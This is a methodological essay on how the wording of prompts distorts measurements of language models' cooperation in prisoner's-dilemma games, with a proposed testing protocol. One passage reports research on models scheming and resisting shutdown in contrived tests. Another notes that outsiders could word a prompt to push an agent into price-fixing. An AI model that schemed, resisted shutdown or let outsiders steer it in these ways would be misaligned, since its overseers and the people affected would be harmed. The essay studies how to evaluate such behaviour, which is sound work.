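Comparing models helps to identify how a prompt's wording distorts cooperation scores. If the wording shifts every model's score by the same amount, the models can still be compared with each other, but if it shifts only some models' scores, no single correction will work.

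But stability alone is a poor standard. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest an additional check of whether a model responds to payoffs, although they report no results from it. The check assumes that

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ))

where Δ is the expected gain from cooperating, as a fraction of the game's payoff range, and λ is the model's sensitivity to payoffs, which cannot be negative. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating is worth 1.5 points and defecting 3, so Δ is −0.3. A's 20% in the payoff table then gives a λ of about 4.6. Cooperation rates of 60% and 90% are above anything the formula allows in this game, so the check sets λ to zero. B therefore gets a perfect robustness score and no payoff sensitivity at all.

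The check counts only the stated points, so it can't distinguish a model that weighs its partner's gain against its own loss from one that ignores the game. Changing the payoffs would help, because the first model should cooperate less as its own loss grows.

### Sensitivity as a reasonable response

Words can tell a player what others are likely to do, who else the choice affects and which norms apply. Experiments on people suggest that a game's title can help players coordinate. A player who ignored all such information would be less sensible and no more reliable. This fits Cronbach and Meehl's view that stable scores can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory of the construct. For example, identical readings every day would be a reason to doubt a test of mood.

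In Messick's example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Likewise, the ability to read a social situation is irrelevant if "cooperativeness" means a fixed preference for the cooperative action, but essential if the word means cooperating when cooperation is appropriate.

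Evaluators therefore have to say which meaning they intend. Jacobs and Wallach observe that some disputes about how to measure a concept are really about what it means, and so about values. When two firms keep their prices high, an evaluator who considers only the firms will record cooperation, while one who considers the customers will record harm. More data cannot settle that disagreement. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark articles they reviewed defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, a problem they say is common in alignment benchmarks.

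A clear definition also exposes a limit of the prisoner's dilemma. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, define cooperativeness as a preference for joint outcomes, competitiveness as a preference for relative advantage, and altruism as placing value on other players' gains. They treat these as separate traits and note that an agent can be both cooperative and competitive, as in team games. The prisoner's dilemma offers only two actions for all of these motives:

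| What the player wants | Best action with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|
| Most points for itself | Defect |
| The largest lead over the partner | Defect |
| Most points for the partner | Cooperate |
| The largest total | Cooperate |

A model may defect to maximise its own payoff, whatever its partner gets, or to get a higher payoff than its partner. These two aims could lead to very different behaviour in another game, but a cooperation rate can't distinguish them under any frame.

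Calling sensitivity to framing reasonable can excuse any result, because someone can always explain afterwards why the word "community" raised cooperation, or why it lowered cooperation in Bonn. An evaluator who believes that a model is responding to information should say in advance what that information is and test what follows from it.

- The same information in different words should produce the same choice. Gemma 4 31B failed this test when Kundu and colleagues described differences instead of similarities.
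- An effect should disappear when the information no longer matters, as with a title that changes only expectations once the partner has moved.
- An effect should run in the direction that the information supports. If the information is that outsiders will suffer, GPT-4's choices about armies and price-fixing passed this test, but GPT-3.5's did not.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that someone whose predictions keep failing can no longer claim that the test measures the construct. By that standard, "reasonable response" describes only some models' reactions to some frames well.

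### A profile instead of a score

A third approach is to report only that A cooperates 90% of the time in community frames and 20% in payoff tables. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of a single score to measure a propensity, or tendency to behave in a particular way, because the score depends on the benchmark's mix of situations. They add that too much of a propensity, unlike too much of a capability, can do as much harm as too little.

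Their alternative gives each test item a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. A model is likely to act well on the item if its level of the propensity, θ, falls between them:

P(success) = K × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off near the limits, and K sets the highest probability to 1. An agent might need θ above 1 to pass an item that proposes sharing safety data, and θ below −1 to pass one that proposes fixing prices. An agent that agrees to everything would pass the first item and fail the second.

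This method treats when to cooperate as a property of the items, which is better than counting every cooperative choice as good. But it still describes each model with a single θ. An agent with good judgement would share the data and refuse to fix prices, which would require a θ both above 1 and below −1, so the formula would fit it badly.

The evidence for the method is encouraging but doesn't yet cover cooperation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six model families towards different levels of four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and willingness to answer without the necessary knowledge. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks.

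Romero and colleagues extended the approach to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, and set the test items for each in ten contexts. One model wrote the items and recorded the range of θ that each required, and another model judged the range without seeing that record. Their ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items. On 83.2%, the lower limits differed by at most one level on a seven-level scale, and so did the upper limits. This comparison checks the items and does not estimate how cooperative any AI system is.

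A profile that lists a separate cooperation score for every wording records past results but does not predict how a model will respond to a new wording. It becomes useful when frames fall into groups that produce similar behaviour, such as "the partner is a competitor" or "outsiders bear the loss". An evaluator can test a grouping by checking whether it predicts a model's choices in stories that were not used to create it.

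With profiles, evaluators can also set a safety threshold for each frame. Messick notes that a total score lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another, and that a school could instead set a minimum for each skill before it admits a student to calculus. A rule that requires 50% cooperation on average would pass both A and B, but one that requires 50% in every frame would fail A. The stricter rule makes more sense for safety, since cooperation in one deployment does not undo the damage from a conflict in another.

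### How much of the score belongs to the model

Evaluators can estimate how far a single ranking is justified by dividing each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + frame effect + model-by-frame effect + noise

The overall average for A and B is 57.5%. The model effect is only 2.5 points, the distance of each model's own average from the overall one. The community frame raises the two models' average by 17.5 points, and the payoff table lowers it by the same amount. Each cell differs by a further 17.5 points from what these two effects predict, because changing the frame moves A's score by 70 points and B's by none. Each part's share of the variance is its square divided by the sum of the three squares.

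The table below also shows the shares for the eight models whose GT-HarmBench results appeared earlier, based on how often both copies of a model cooperated in the stories and in the bare tables.

| Part of the variance | Models A and B | Eight GT-HarmBench models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1% | 32% |
| Frame | 49.5% | 46% |
| Model-by-frame | 49.5% | 22% |

The GT-HarmBench shares are only illustrative, because they cover eight of the fifteen models and two presentations. Six of the eight never cooperated with copies of themselves when given only the payoff tables, so nearly all of the differences between models come from the story versions.

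A large frame effect that shifts all models' scores by a similar amount does little to change a leaderboard's ranking, but it makes a fixed threshold unreliable. Every model might meet a 50% cooperation requirement in one story and miss it in another. A large model-by-frame effect, in which the frame shifts some models' scores more than others, makes both unreliable because it also changes the order of the models.

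If frame effects have a standard deviation of 30 points and model-by-frame effects have a standard deviation of 20, the difference between two models compared in a single random frame has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28 points, from the model-by-frame effects alone. An evaluator would need about 31 random frames to reduce the 95% margin of error to 10 points. When a single model's score is compared with a threshold, the standard deviation is √(30² + 20²), or about 36 points, with one frame and 11 points with ten. Repeating runs in the same frame would not reduce any of these figures.

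Repeated runs are still necessary to separate the model-by-frame effect from noise. Zhu and Chang used them to make the equivalent separation for the four hotel buyers whose results they rechecked, with buyers in place of models and the safeguard in place of the frame. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 49.9% of the variance, differences between buyers for 24.1%, the buyer-by-safeguard effect for 21.1%, and the safeguard for 4.9%. These four buyers were extreme cases, so the percentages don't apply to buyers in general. But with only one run per buyer and condition, Zhu and Chang could not have separated the buyer-by-safeguard effect from noise.

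The calculation also assumes that the frames are a random sample from some larger set. Cronbach and Meehl similarly require the makers of any test that claims to cover a subject to define the universe of possible items and sample from it systematically. Benchmark designers often skip this step. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part. Robinson and Burden's grid of topics, relationships and settings is a step towards defining a universe of frames, but most game experiments use a few stories that their designers happened to think of.

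### Capability, propensity and a particular deployment

Messick argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A 90% cooperation score could therefore be good evidence for one claim about a model but poor evidence for another.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A can carry out a cooperative strategy | Success on instruction, above chance, with letters and option order varied |
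| Propensity | A tends to cooperate with other agents | Choices without such instructions across a defined range of frames, plus correct predictions for new frames |
| Behaviour in a named deployment | As a buyer for a particular firm, A keeps its agreements with suppliers | Trials with the firm's own prompts, tools and suppliers, followed by a comparison with its records |

Framing causes the least trouble for claims about capability. One convincing series of successes shows that a model can do something, but failure under one wording may mean only that the wording confused the model.

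Claims about propensity are much harder to support. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of those projects, reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

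Summerfield and colleagues argue that many tests for scheming also steer the model. In these tests, researchers give a model a goal, put it under pressure and leave an unethical route to success, then count the model as scheming if it takes that route. Such a result shows that the model can produce the behaviour, but is weak evidence of how often it would do so in a less contrived situation.

They also suspect that some results are alarming mainly because of their cover stories. A model given conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut down may waver between them, and researchers may describe this as resistance to shutdown. A model that must recommend dessert A but is shown that dessert B is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

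An evaluator could apply the same control to an arms race scenario by rewriting it as a dispute over a shared kitchen with identical payoffs. If the model defected equally often in both versions, its defection in the arms race would be weak evidence of a special attitude to weapons. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the danger of weapons is a legitimate reason to choose differently. Cooperation in the kitchen version would not show that the model is safe with weapons.

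Summerfield and colleagues also recommend ruling out the mundane explanation that a model is following its instructions. Instruction-following could still account for the defections in CoopEval.

A model has been compared to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't reveal how the actor behaves off stage. But a claim about a specific deployment concerns only how the model behaves in its role. A firm that uses a model as a hard-bargaining buyer needs to know how it bargains, whether or not there is a stable character behind the role. This makes the claim simpler, but the evidence for it applies only until the firm changes the prompt, the suppliers or the model.

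The firm also needs to compare cooperation scores with outcomes that were not used to calculate them, such as broken agreements. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate why with American healthcare programmes that used patients' predicted costs to measure their needs. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, partly because their access to care had been unequal. A cooperation score could likewise predict an agent's choices in further games but not whether it honours a contract.

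### Should evaluators test only realistic frames?

The most serious objection to this concern with wording is that a deployed agent always sees its task framed in some way, never as a bare payoff table. Evaluators could therefore sample realistic prompts and measure how the agent behaves, without worrying about whether different labels would change its choices. Measurement theory gives this some support, since Messick wants tests to represent the situations that matter in practice. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

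The argument works for a firm that writes its own prompts and keeps good records. If 80% of its cases resemble the community frame and the rest the payoff table, A will cooperate 76% of the time and B 60%. A firm that wants cooperation should choose A, no matter how sensitive A is to wording.

But the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that percentage. Customers write their own prompts, often in private, and change them after release, and other agents supply part of the text the model reads. Small errors in estimating the percentage can reverse the choice. If the developer estimates that 65% of cases will resemble the community frame, A looks better, by 65.5% to 60%. If the true share is 50%, B is better, by 60% to 55%.

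Outsiders can also choose the wording. Someone who wants an agent to join a price-fixing scheme can call it a partnership, much as the UBS trader in Margolin's simulation added blame to a request. The relevant figure is then the highest cooperation rate an outsider can induce, which is at least 90% for A and at least 60% for B. For an outsider who wants to provoke a conflict, it is the lowest rate, which is at most 20% for A and at most 60% for B. On this evidence B is the safer choice in both cases, which the models' averages don't show. The danger from either model could be greater than these figures suggest, because an outsider may find a wording that the evaluator never tried.

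Realistic stories also differ in many ways, so evaluators still need pairs of prompts that differ in only one detail. Knowing which detail changed a model's choice helps evaluators predict its behaviour on untested prompts.

The objection shows that a model should not be required to behave identically in every frame, but it is still reasonable to require that the model's choices not depend on wording that adds no relevant information. A developer that publishes only an average score across realistic frames has not shown that its model meets this narrower requirement, and may have chosen the frames in which the model looks best.

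## Which practices of experimental economics carry over

Experimental economists have spent half a century developing methods to keep wording, confusion and guesswork from distorting people's choices in games. They designed these methods for paid participants who remember what happened earlier in a session. A language model isn't paid, can start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and can answer the same question thousands of times. Some of the methods therefore become easier to apply, others need changing, and a few lose most of their purpose.

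### The case for neutral wording

*Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) sets out induced value theory, which holds that experimenters can control what participants want by paying them according to their choices. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026) lists three conditions for this to work: participants must prefer more reward to less, the reward must depend on what they do, and it must outweigh their other motives. Realistic wording threatens the last condition. Smith warned against calling an abstract commodity "wheat", for example, and wanted the rewards to be "the singular source of valuation" as far as possible.

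Gneezy also reports three reasons that Croson gave in 2005 for leaving out context. Economic theories are meant to apply everywhere, so a test should not depend on a particular setting. A phrase such as "going to court" means different things to different people, which adds noise. Participants can also guess from the context what the experimenter hopes to find.

Smith's argument is weak for models, because there is no payment to outweigh other motives. An evaluator can tell a model to maximise its points, but obeying that instruction is different from wanting money. Croson's point about general theories also matters less, since an evaluator usually wants to predict behaviour in particular settings. Her concerns about noise and hints still apply. Neutral wording also has a practical advantage, because other laboratories can easily reproduce a short abstract text.

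### When context helps

Alekseev, Charness and Gneezy (2017) tabulated 24 studies that varied the context of a task. Context changed behaviour in 16, changed it only in certain cases in five, and made no difference in three. They distinguish abstract wording ("Player A") from meaningful wording ("buyer" and "seller") and from evocative wording ("bribe"), which can arouse strong feelings.

Meaningful wording often helps people understand a task. In Wason's selection task, participants see four cards and must choose the ones that could disprove a rule. Gneezy describes a 2023 experiment by Enke and colleagues in which roughly 20% of people solved an abstract version and roughly 60% solved one about the drinking age in a bar. Raising the reward from nothing to several months' salary made no significant difference on this task.

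But context can also mislead. In a contest that Alekseev and colleagues review, describing the players as tour companies helped the weaker players but led the stronger ones to make worse choices. Other researchers have suggested that people given a familiar story may follow a remembered routine instead of reasoning. This is a serious concern for language models, whose training data probably includes many discussions of both the selection task and the prisoner's dilemma.

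Alekseev and colleagues conclude that evocative wording either leaves behaviour unchanged or changes it in a desirable way. Whether a change is desirable depends on what the researcher wants to study. In one bribery experiment, people offered fewer bribes when the instructions used the word "bribe", which is desirable if the aim is to learn about real bribery. In another, loaded wording had no significant effect. Alekseev and colleagues also warn that the freedom to choose emotional wording lets researchers manipulate their results, and they ask researchers to justify their choice and publish their instructions.

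Matching the wording to the behaviour a researcher wants to predict has better support. Alekseev and colleagues cite a study of attitudes to risk in which a general question predicted behaviour fairly well overall, but a question about health risks best predicted smoking. A firm that wants to know how an agent will treat suppliers should likewise ask about suppliers. Political scientists face the same choice between abstract and detailed designs. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues question whether adding context means giving up control.

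### The frames that people supply

Neutral instructions may not leave a game without a frame. Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean*, had 809 Americans play a single prisoner's dilemma online. Some read neutral instructions. Others read that they were on a team, that they could jointly protect themselves against losses, or that they were competing in a market. Mutual cooperation earned each player 12 cents more than mutual defection in one payoff table and 4 cents more in the other. The regression coefficients imply these cooperation rates:

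| Frame | Larger gain from cooperation | Smaller gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 54% |
| Team | 73% | 48% |
| Joint protection | 77% | 39% |
| Market competition | 57% | 39% |

The neutral and team versions did not differ significantly under either table, while the competition version lowered cooperation under both. (Bernold and colleagues' review lists the team effect as positive, but it is slightly negative according to these coefficients.) Engel and Rand conclude that people interpret a neutral game as cooperative.

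Similar averages are only indirect evidence of that. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the neutral and team versions is about 12 to 14 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The neutral group may also have had no story in mind, and the team wording may have been too weak to change anything.

*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* tests the idea more directly. Eriksson and Strimling asked people whether an untitled public goods game clearly reminded them of teamwork. Other participants played the same game under the title "The Teamwork Game" or "The Paying Taxes Game". Each player had 100 units, and the table shows average contributions.

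| Version | Teamwork in mind or in the title | No teamwork in mind, or taxes in the title |
|---|---|---|
| No title, imaginary money | 55.9 | 44.7 |
| Title, imaginary money | 56.9 | 40.7 |
| No title, real money, association asked afterwards | 56.6 | 48.5 |
| No title, real money, association asked first | 52.7 | 39.1 |
| Title, real money | 58.6 | 49.9 |

People who thought of teamwork unprompted contributed about as much as people who saw the word in the title. Between 61% and 80% of players made this association, depending on the version, so players who read the same neutral instructions were in effect playing under different frames.

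The comparison between players without a title is correlational, and generous people may be more likely to think of teamwork. Eriksson and Strimling therefore added a sentence saying, in one version, that people commonly put in all of their money and, in the other, that they commonly put in none. The "all" sentence raised the share who thought of teamwork from 63% to 79%. With real money, it also raised contributions by 14.1 units, of which the researchers attribute 3.6 to the association with teamwork. This estimate doesn't prove that thinking of teamwork caused people to contribute more, because the experiment changed what they expected of others and only measured what came to mind.

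The default frame may be different for models. Most recent models defect when they see only a payoff table, which suggests that they may treat it as a textbook exercise, whereas Engel and Rand's participants behaved as if they were on a team. If so, comparing a model's "neutral" cooperation rate with a human one could mean comparing cooperation under two different frames. An evaluator can easily investigate this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what real situation the game resembles.

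A neutral version should therefore be one condition among several. It gives laboratories a common reference point and shows how much a story changes behaviour, but there is no special reason to think it reveals a model's true disposition. If it were the standard, results would depend on whatever frame the model inferred, and the reader would not know what that frame was.

### Counterbalancing and its limits

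Economists vary the order and names of options so that a preference for a position or letter averages out. Models have such preferences too, so the practice carries over unchanged. Suppose a model cooperates 70% of the time when the cooperative option comes first and 50% when it comes second. Let c be its cooperation rate without any position bias, and let b be the amount that coming first adds and coming second subtracts:

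c + b = 70 and c − b = 50

Adding the equations gives an estimated cooperation rate of c = 60%, and subtracting them gives a position bias of b = 10 points. An evaluator who always listed cooperation first would have reported 70%.

This calculation assumes that the bias is equally large in both directions, which is impossible near the ends of the scale. If a model's unbiased rate is 95% and the bias is 10 points, the rate can fall to 85% but rise only to 100%. The average is then 92.5%, and the estimated bias is 7.5 points.

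The average can be much further off if the bias works in another way. For example, a model might pick the first option without considering the game in half of its runs, and cooperate in 90% of the rest. It would then cooperate 95% of the time when cooperation is listed first and 45% when it is listed second. The average of 70% is 20 points below the model's cooperation rate when it considers the game, and it doesn't show how often the model picks the first option out of habit.

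Position can also interact with the letters. In this invented example, a model favours cooperation only when it is called J and comes first:

| Name of the cooperative option | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| J | 90% | 50% |
| F | 50% | 50% |

The average of all four versions is 60%. An evaluator who always lists J before F and swaps only their meanings gets 70%, the average of the 90% cell and the bottom-right 50% cell. An evaluator who always lists F before J gets 50%. Both designs look counterbalanced because they use each letter and each position equally often. An evaluator can see the problem only by running all four versions, and should publish all four rates along with their average.

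Each extra version of an experiment requires more participants when the subjects are people, but only a few more lines of code when the subject is a model. The software that Engel and colleagues built for their experiments takes a list of alternatives for each part of a prompt and runs every combination. Evaluators still have to decide what to vary, and the important details are not always obvious. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less when the same persona appeared as a descriptive bullet list instead of plain prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds had only small effects.

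### Checking what the player understood

Economists test comprehension because a confused participant's choice reveals little about their preferences. In *Instructions*, Freeman, Petersen and Tong (2022) used a one-shot task in which they could identify any choice that failed to maximise money. Such choices were common under plain, fairly standard instructions. Some combinations of methods for reinforcing the instructions halved the number of these choices, and improving the content of the instructions had a similar effect.

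Participants who misunderstand a game can appear to cooperate out of kindness. In Engel and Rand's experiment, 39.3% of participants failed at least one question about which choices maximised each player's earnings, and their odds of cooperating were about twice as high as everyone else's. In the neutral version with the larger gain, the estimated cooperation rates were 82% for those who failed and 69% for those who passed. The frames had similar effects when the researchers excluded those who failed, but the overall level of cooperation depended on whether participants understood the game.

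Asking a model to state the payoffs is useful even when the prompt hasn't been translated. Evaluators should ask these questions in separate conversations, because asking which action earns the most just before the choice may suggest an answer. An economist can exclude participants who misunderstood the game, but if a model gives wrong answers in 20% of the separate conversations, the evaluator can't tell which of its choices came from a similar misreading. The evaluator therefore has to rewrite the prompt and test it again.

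Economists also ask players to predict what others will do, and often pay for accuracy. In their experiment with real money, Eriksson and Strimling gave $10 to the person whose guess came closest to the average contribution. A model has no use for the $10, but the evaluator can still tell it the scoring rule. The blog post *In the real world people have goals and beliefs* (2023) explains that if researchers don't say how they will evaluate an answer, participants may each interpret the task differently, and nobody can say what a good answer would be. The evaluator can then compare the model's forecasts with the recorded choices of the agents it was asked about.

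### Checking what the story says

Stories need an independent check of their payoffs, as the faulty examples in *Framing the Game* showed. Neutral instructions rarely do, because they state the payoffs as numbers. Two people who did not write the stories should read each one with the numbers removed and rank the four outcomes for both players. Each player has 24 possible rankings, so a reader who guessed would match the intended rankings for both players about once in 576 attempts, compared with once in six when choosing the game from a list of six.

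The readers should also write down anything in the story that the payoff table leaves out, such as a friendship between the players or a cost to customers. Such details need not disqualify a story, but the evaluator has to know about them to interpret the result. A language model can screen the stories first, preferably a different model from the one that wrote them.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

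People who know they are in an experiment may try to give the researcher the expected result. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) cites a 2010 review by Zizzo that discusses two sources of such demand effects: social pressure from the experimenter and participants' inferences about how they ought to behave. A language model may have nobody to please in the ordinary sense, but its developers trained it to follow requests, and it can infer what a prompt is for.

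De Quidt and colleagues measured demand effects by deliberately inducing them. They told some participants that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that the researchers expected them to do less. If these sentences influence people at least as strongly as any hint in the ordinary instructions, behaviour without any demand effect must lie between the two results. In a stronger version, they told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than normal.

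They tried this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks. The weak sentences gave bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations, and the strong ones 0.6. For a yes-or-no question to which about half of people say yes, those equal 6.5 and 30 percentage points. The tasks included trust and dictator games but no prisoner's dilemma.

The same method can bound a framing effect. Suppose a model in the Community Game cooperates 70% of the time when the prompt includes a sentence predicting more cooperation, and 55% when it includes one predicting less. In the Wall Street Game, the rates are 50% and 30%. The evaluator can then conclude that the "Community" title raises cooperation, but can only place the size of the effect between 55 − 50 = 5 points and 70 − 30 = 40 points.

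The method makes two assumptions that need more care with models. It assumes that participants move in the direction the researcher suggests, so the evaluator must check that the model does. It also assumes that the added sentence is a stronger cue than anything already in the prompt, which may be false if the model has recognised a well-known test. The strong version, which asks for a favour, is probably of little use because a model may treat the request as an order and move all the way to 0% or 100%.

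In a 1985 bargaining experiment, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton told participants they would be "doing us a favour if you simply set out to maximize your winnings". Critics objected that participants could tell from this sentence what result the researchers wanted. Model evaluations often instruct the model to maximise its points, which is open to the same objection. But a model that isn't given a goal must guess what counts as doing well, so a test should include versions with and without the instruction.

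### Memory and deception

Economists often give each participant only one version of a game, even though this requires more people, because someone who sees two versions may guess what the study is about. Evaluators can avoid this trade-off by giving the same model each version in a new conversation.

Economists also refuse to lie to participants, partly to protect later experiments. Gneezy describes a 2008 study by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter that deceived some participants and told them so afterwards. Significantly fewer of them came back for another study, and many of those who returned played differently. Deceiving a model cannot affect its behaviour in later conversations if it has no memory of earlier ones, although published prompts may end up in the training text of later models.

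Credibility still matters within a single conversation. If a prompt says that a real person will receive the money and the model does not believe it, the choice is weak evidence of how the model treats people. Evaluators can often make their statements true at no cost, for example by matching each choice with one that another agent has already made, so that the other player really exists.

### Repeated samples are not new subjects

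Engel and colleagues suggest that repeated answers from a model at a nonzero temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, can serve as the machine equivalent of a sample of people. But all the answers come from one model, as with their 200 pairs of GPT-4 agents, and the experimenter chooses how much the answers vary.

Suppose an evaluator writes five frames, collects 300 answers to each, and finds cooperation rates of 12%, 31%, 50%, 69% and 88%. The average is 50%. If all 1,500 answers count as independent, its standard error is

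√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500) ≈ 0.013

and the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. But the five rates have a standard deviation of 0.30. If the evaluator wants to generalise to other frames of the same kind, the standard error is closer to

0.30 / √5 ≈ 0.13

With only five frames, the margin of error is about 37 percentage points either way. Collecting 15,000 answers to the same five frames would cut the standard error across answers to 0.004 but leave the standard error across frames at 0.13. Spreading the original 1,500 answers over 50 frames would reduce the standard error across frames to about 0.04.

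The smaller figure is correct for a claim about those five texts and nothing else. The right unit of analysis depends on the claim:

| Claim | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|
| How this model answers this prompt | One independent run |
| How this model behaves across a kind of situation | One frame |
| How language models in general behave | One model, or one family of related models |

Each run of a repeated game should count as one observation, however many rounds it has. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* runs each condition 30 times and counts each ten-round game as one observation.

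### Registering the plan

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data, so that they cannot choose whichever result looks best. Preregistration is even more necessary for model evaluations than for human experiments, because evaluators can so easily run another attempt. In the five-frame example, an evaluator who published only one frame could accurately report a cooperation rate of 12% or 88%, depending on the frame they chose.

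The same paper on robustness audits proposes an "audit card" for this purpose. Researchers state their claim, list the changes they will make to the prompt, say which of them ought to matter, and decide in advance what would count as preserving the result. If the result is sensitive to a relevant change, the claim applies more narrowly. If it is sensitive to an irrelevant change, that suggests the result depends on how the researchers built the test. Registration also makes gaps visible, such as the tests of goals and personalities that Affonso planned alongside the cover stories but did not run at scale.

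### A protocol for one cooperation test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model cooperates in one-off dealings with another AI agent when nobody else is affected. This is one way to run the test:

1. **Define and sample the frames.** Cross three relationships (partners, strangers and competitors) with ten settings, such as purchasing, scheduling and data sharing, and write one story for each of the 30 combinations. Add a neutral version and a bare payoff table as references.
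2. **Check the stories.** Have two readers rank the outcomes in every story, which takes 60 readings, and rewrite any story that either reader does not recognise as a prisoner's dilemma.
3. **Register the plan.** Fix the model version, the prompts, the treatment of unreadable replies and the main claim. The claim might be that the model cooperates more than half the time on average when the prompt states no goal.
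4. **Vary what should not matter.** Run each presentation with both option orders and both assignments of the letters, and use different pairs of letters for different stories.
5. **Vary what should or might matter.** Use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in half of the runs and 10, 9, 1 and 0 in the other half. Tell the model to maximise its points in half of each set, and state no goal in the rest.
6. **Run the separate checks.** Test comprehension, beliefs and associations in new conversations, and add the two weak demand sentences to ten randomly chosen stories.

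One run here means one new conversation with one answer.

| Part of the test | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 30 stories × 4 order-and-letter versions × 2 payoff tables × 2 goals × 5 repeats | 2,400 |
| Reference versions | 2 presentations × 4 versions × 2 payoff tables × 2 goals × 25 repeats | 800 |
| Comprehension | 32 presentations × 2 payoff tables × 5 repeats | 320 |
| Beliefs | 32 presentations × 2 payoff tables × 5 repeats | 320 |
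| Associations | 2 reference versions × 30 repeats | 60 |
| Demand sentences | 10 stories × 4 versions × 2 sentences × 5 repeats | 400 |
| Total for one model | | 4,300 |

The main estimate uses the 600 story runs with the original payoffs and no stated goal. If cooperation rates vary between stories with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the estimate's margin of error is about 12 points. Doubling the number of stories would reduce it to about 8 points, but doubling the repeats would hardly change it. To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same stories and analyse the difference between the models' cooperation rates story by story.

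The published results should include the rate for every story, the average with a margin of error calculated across stories, and separate averages for partners, strangers and competitors. Each of those three averages covers only ten stories, so its margin of error is about 22 points. The results should also include the rates for the four order-and-letter versions, the effects of the payoffs and the stated goal, the number of unreadable replies, and the full prompts.

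The paper on robustness audits addresses the objection about cost by requiring less evidence for more modest claims. An exploratory study could use ten stories, each in four order-and-letter versions run five times, for a total of 200 runs. Even the full test is small compared with Garra's $100 pricing experiments. Writing and checking 30 good stories will probably take more effort than running them.

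The result applies only to the model version tested. In Affonso's experiments, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and the later GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. After an update, repeating the 600 runs behind the main estimate would be enough to detect a change of that size.
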